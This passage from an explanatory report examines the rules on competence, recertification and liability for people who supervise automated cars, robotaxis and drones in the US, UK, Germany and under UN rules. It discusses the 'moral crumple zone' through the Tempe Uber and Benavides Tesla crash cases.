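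Until it has done so, it shouldn't count on retraining people after a problem appears. Gan and Gan describe a team that loses 10% of its skill each month and whose new training takes four months to have any effect (the month is an illustrative unit). If the team starts with exactly the skill it needs, it has 73% of that skill by the last month of waiting. To stay good enough throughout, it has to start with about 1.37 times the required skill (1/0.9³).

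## Rules on the supervisor's competence and liability

US regulators require airline pilots and nuclear reactor operators to have practised recently. The rules for people who supervise automated cars and drones are much lighter. These supervisors generally need a licence and some initial training, and many must pay attention while they work, but hardly any rules require them to show that they have kept their skill.

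The table compares American and UN rules in force in December 2026, except for California's location requirement for remote drivers, which starts in 2028. Most California entries come from the public-road testing rules in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*.

| Person | Licence and initial training | Later proof of skill | Attention | Place and number of vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver, Level 2 car | Ordinary driving licence | Usually none | Must watch the road throughout | In the car; one |
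| Driver, Level 3 car (UN rules) | Ordinary driving licence | None | May look away but must be able to take over | In the driver's seat; one |
| Test driver, California | Licence held for three years, good driving record, company course | Driving record only | Must monitor the car and be able to take over at once | In the driver's seat; one |
| Remote driver, California | Same record, state permit, company certification for each task | Driving record only | Company must assess the risk of fatigue | In the US from 2028; no fixed number |
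| Remote assistant, California | Any valid driving licence, company certification for each type of request | No fixed interval | No specific rule | Anywhere; company explains its staffing |
| Small-drone pilot, FAA | Written test, no flying test | Online course every two years | Must keep the drone in sight, unless the FAA grants a waiver | Near the drone; one, unless the FAA grants a waiver |

### Drivers in the car

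UN regulations govern the design of cars rather than their drivers. Carmakers must meet these regulations to sell in countries that apply them, including Japan, the UK and European Union members, but not the United States. Regulation No. 157 requires Level 3 cars to check that the driver is in the seat, belted and responsive. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must bring itself to a stop, normally starting no sooner than ten seconds after the request.

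Regulation No. 171 covers Level 2 systems and took effect in September 2024. It requires the car to warn a driver who looks away from the road for more than about five seconds, and to escalate if the driver doesn't respond. Both regulations deal with inattention, but neither takes account of when the driver last drove by hand.

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat of a self-driving car is the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, that person is immune from prosecution for how it drives, and the company behind the system is responsible instead. The immunity ends if the car signals the person to take over and the time allowed runs out. If nobody in the vehicle is in charge, a licensed operator has to oversee it.

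The Act doesn't treat a car as self-driving if someone has to monitor it and be ready to intervene at once, so drivers using partial automation get no immunity. Much of the Act depends on further regulations, and in June 2025 the government aimed to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, with small pilot services before then.

### Remote staff

American states license drivers, while the federal government regulates vehicles. This division leaves a gap in the rules for remote staff, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) found no federal standards for their work. In February 2026, only Florida required remote staff to be in the United States, and no federal or state law explicitly required them to be sober on duty, according to the office's letters to the companies.

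California has since adopted the most detailed American rules. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced them on 28 April. Some provisions took effect immediately and others later. A remote driver must have held a licence for three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured anyone. Remote drivers of heavy lorries also face drug and alcohol tests and limits on working hours.

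A remote assistant needs only a valid licence and the company's training. The company must assess the assistant's knowledge and certify them separately for each type of request. The DMV confirmed to legislators that the licence can be foreign, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

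The testing rules set no maximum number of cars per assistant, but companies must explain to the DMV how they set the number of people on duty. Since 1 July 2026, they have also had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know the car's situation. This is a sensible rule after the hotline delays during San Francisco's power cut, because it measures the service people need.

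A fixed staffing ratio could have given remote assistants less practice. An earlier version of a California bill, SB 1246, would have required at least one remote worker for every three cars, according to *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, a Reason Foundation piece opposing the bill. A fleet of 3,000 cars would need 1,000 people on duty, or about 4,200 employees in total. If each car needed help once an hour for one minute, as in the earlier example, each assistant would answer three requests an hour and sit idle for 95% of the shift. With 70 people on duty, each would answer about 43 requests an hour.

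California's SB 1246 became law on 30 September 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 1246*, 2026). The bill sent to the governor required remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a US licence, according to a summary from the office of Senator Dave Cortese, who wrote the bill (*Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*). That requirement takes effect in 2028, according to IBTimes UK (*California Robotaxi Law 2028*, 2026). Cortese's summary mentions neither remote assistants nor a staffing ratio. If the summary is complete, Waymo can keep its assistants in the Philippines as long as they only give advice.

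Germany treats supervision as a technical job. Since 2021 its law has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas if a "technical supervisor" is available to switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre that it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously. A 2022 ordinance requires a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, as well as a driving licence and training. An engineering degree may help a supervisor diagnose a failed sensor, but there is no obvious reason it would help them recognise a school bus. Remote driving comes under a separate ordinance that took effect in December 2025.

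### Drones in sight and out of sight

Most commercial drone pilots in the United States fly under the FAA's Part 107. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that they, or observers working with them, must keep the drone in view throughout the flight unless the FAA grants a waiver. A new pilot passes a written test on subjects such as weather and airspace but does not have to show an examiner that they can fly. The refresher every two years also covers only knowledge, so a pilot could stay qualified for a decade without flying.

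The FAA has proposed Part 108, a separate set of rules for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. It would replace what DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) calls a "patchwork of waivers and exemptions". The FAA assumes that software will do the flying. Supervisors would not need a pilot certificate, and the company would be responsible for training them. This is reasonable for delivery drones that nobody can steer by hand, but it makes the company's training the main check on supervisors' competence.

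Part 108 is not yet in force. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025, and the law gives it until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the White House office that reviews regulations received the rule on 10 July and still had it on 3 December.

### Proof that lasts

California keeps checking its test drivers and remote drivers after they qualify. Their employers must enrol them in a state programme that reports new driving offences and crashes, and must remove anyone who no longer meets the requirements. These checks should catch reckless drivers, but they won't catch someone who brakes badly after two years of supervising, because a person who hardly drives can have a clean record.

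The testing rules require test drivers to practise recovering from hazardous situations and to receive instruction suited to their experience and the maturity of the system. But the rules set no date by which drivers must repeat this training. They set none for remote assistants either, so Waymo's six-monthly recertification goes beyond the requirements.

California could fix this cheaply. Companies must already list the types of request each assistant can handle. The DMV could add an expiry date to each entry and automatically renew the entry if the assistant had recently answered enough requests of that type correctly. Assistants would then need extra training only for the rare types.

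### Whether assistants need a local licence

Markey argues that remote assistants should generally hold a US driving licence. They influence what a car does on American roads, where the rules may differ from those in their own countries, and a licence shows that they have met a minimum standard. In his letters, he adds that it can be hard to tell driving a car from giving its software specific directions. For example, an assistant who draws a path around a lorry has in effect chosen where the car will go.

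The companies reply that the car still drives itself and can reject bad advice. The Reason Foundation also objects to applying the same rules to remote drivers and assistants, because their tasks are so different, and it considers requiring a California licence arbitrary. California's current rules partly reflect this distinction by requiring a good driving record for remote drivers but not for assistants.

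Remote assistants need to know the traffic rules, since the Waymo car in Austin followed an assistant's wrong answer. But a driving test taken years ago is weak evidence that an assistant remembers what a school bus's signals mean, let alone that they can see them through a robotaxi's cameras. Much of the test also covers steering and parking, which assistants don't do.

Markey's letters compare remote assistants to aircraft dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground and share responsibility for them with the captain. American dispatchers don't need a pilot's licence, but they must pass written and practical tests in dispatching. Airline dispatchers must also keep up their training and spend about five hours a year observing flight crews at work, in the air or in a simulator. The comparison suggests that a similar certificate would be a better rule for remote assistants. It could test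 local road rules and the use of the company's screens. Where the assistant lived would then matter mainly for security, privacy and latency, which a driving licence doesn't improve.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company that built it. One of her examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447.

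The idea claims that the person had little real control and that they received more of the blame than that control justified. Each claim needs separate evidence. Many people who are blamed for crashes had ample control.

Under the FAA's proposed drone rules, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would in some circumstances have to give way to drones flying beyond their operators' sight. A pilot could then be at fault for failing to avoid a small drone, even if they couldn't see it in time. The FAA reopened public comments on this part of the proposal in January 2026.

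When a driverless car makes a mistake, it can be unclear who, if anyone, will be penalised. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send a manufacturer a notice when its car breaks a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The California Assembly Transportation Committee points out that the notice carries no specified penalty, whereas a human driver would face a fine and could eventually lose their licence. The DMV can still restrict a company's fleet, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

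### Tempe: one conviction

Soon after the Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Uber settled with members of the victim's family. Prosecutors announced in March 2019 that they had found no basis for charging the company. In 2020 a grand jury charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

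The distribution of blame after the Uber crash fits Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. Uber's poor oversight and the car's design both contributed to the crash, yet the safety driver was the only person a court convicted.

The claim about control fits less well, because she could have looked up at any time and the brake would have worked. The better objection is that the criminal case dealt only with her share of the responsibility, not Uber's.

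### Benavides: a divided verdict

In April 2019 a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and seriously injuring her companion, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame, partly because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control.

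In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla, finding that the car's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to give adequate warnings. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was

0.33 × 129 ≈ $43 million.

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

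This outcome doesn't fit the moral crumple zone well. The driver had real control and received most of the blame, but the jury also held the manufacturer partly responsible. More than four-fifths of what Tesla was ordered to pay was punitive damages, so the total is a poor measure of how the jury divided the fault. The case also shows that civil courts can assign each party a percentage of the fault, which the Tempe prosecution didn't do.

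### When a driver should answer for not watching

A driver who agrees to watch the road takes on a duty to everyone nearby. Pedestrians never agreed to rely on the software, and they can't tell whether the person behind the wheel is looking. Courts already punish people who read their phones while driving ordinary cars. If automation excused inattention, drivers would have less reason to look up, and manufacturers could sell systems that need supervision to people who don't intend to supervise them. The Tempe operator had also been trained and paid to watch.

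This argument is convincing for both crashes, because both people were looking away for reasons unrelated to loss of skill. It justifies blaming them for what they chose to do, but it doesn't excuse a company that knows people will stop watching and designs its system or staffing as if they will keep watching.

The argument is weaker when people watch and still fail, like the drivers on Pipkorn's test track who trusted the car to avoid an object. Punishing them would not make them more attentive, and the manufacturer is often better placed to correct their false belief.

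Lost skill could be an even harder case. A driver might watch carefully, take over in time and then brake clumsily after a year of letting the car do it. Negligence law generally makes no allowance for inexperience. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent, experienced one. A court would probably treat the out-of-practice driver the same way, even if no law had required practice and the car had never displayed a reminder to practise. That outcome would be closer to Elish's moral crumple zone than either Tempe or Benavides. A reminder would reduce the unfairness, but it would also give the carmaker a defence if the owner later crashed.
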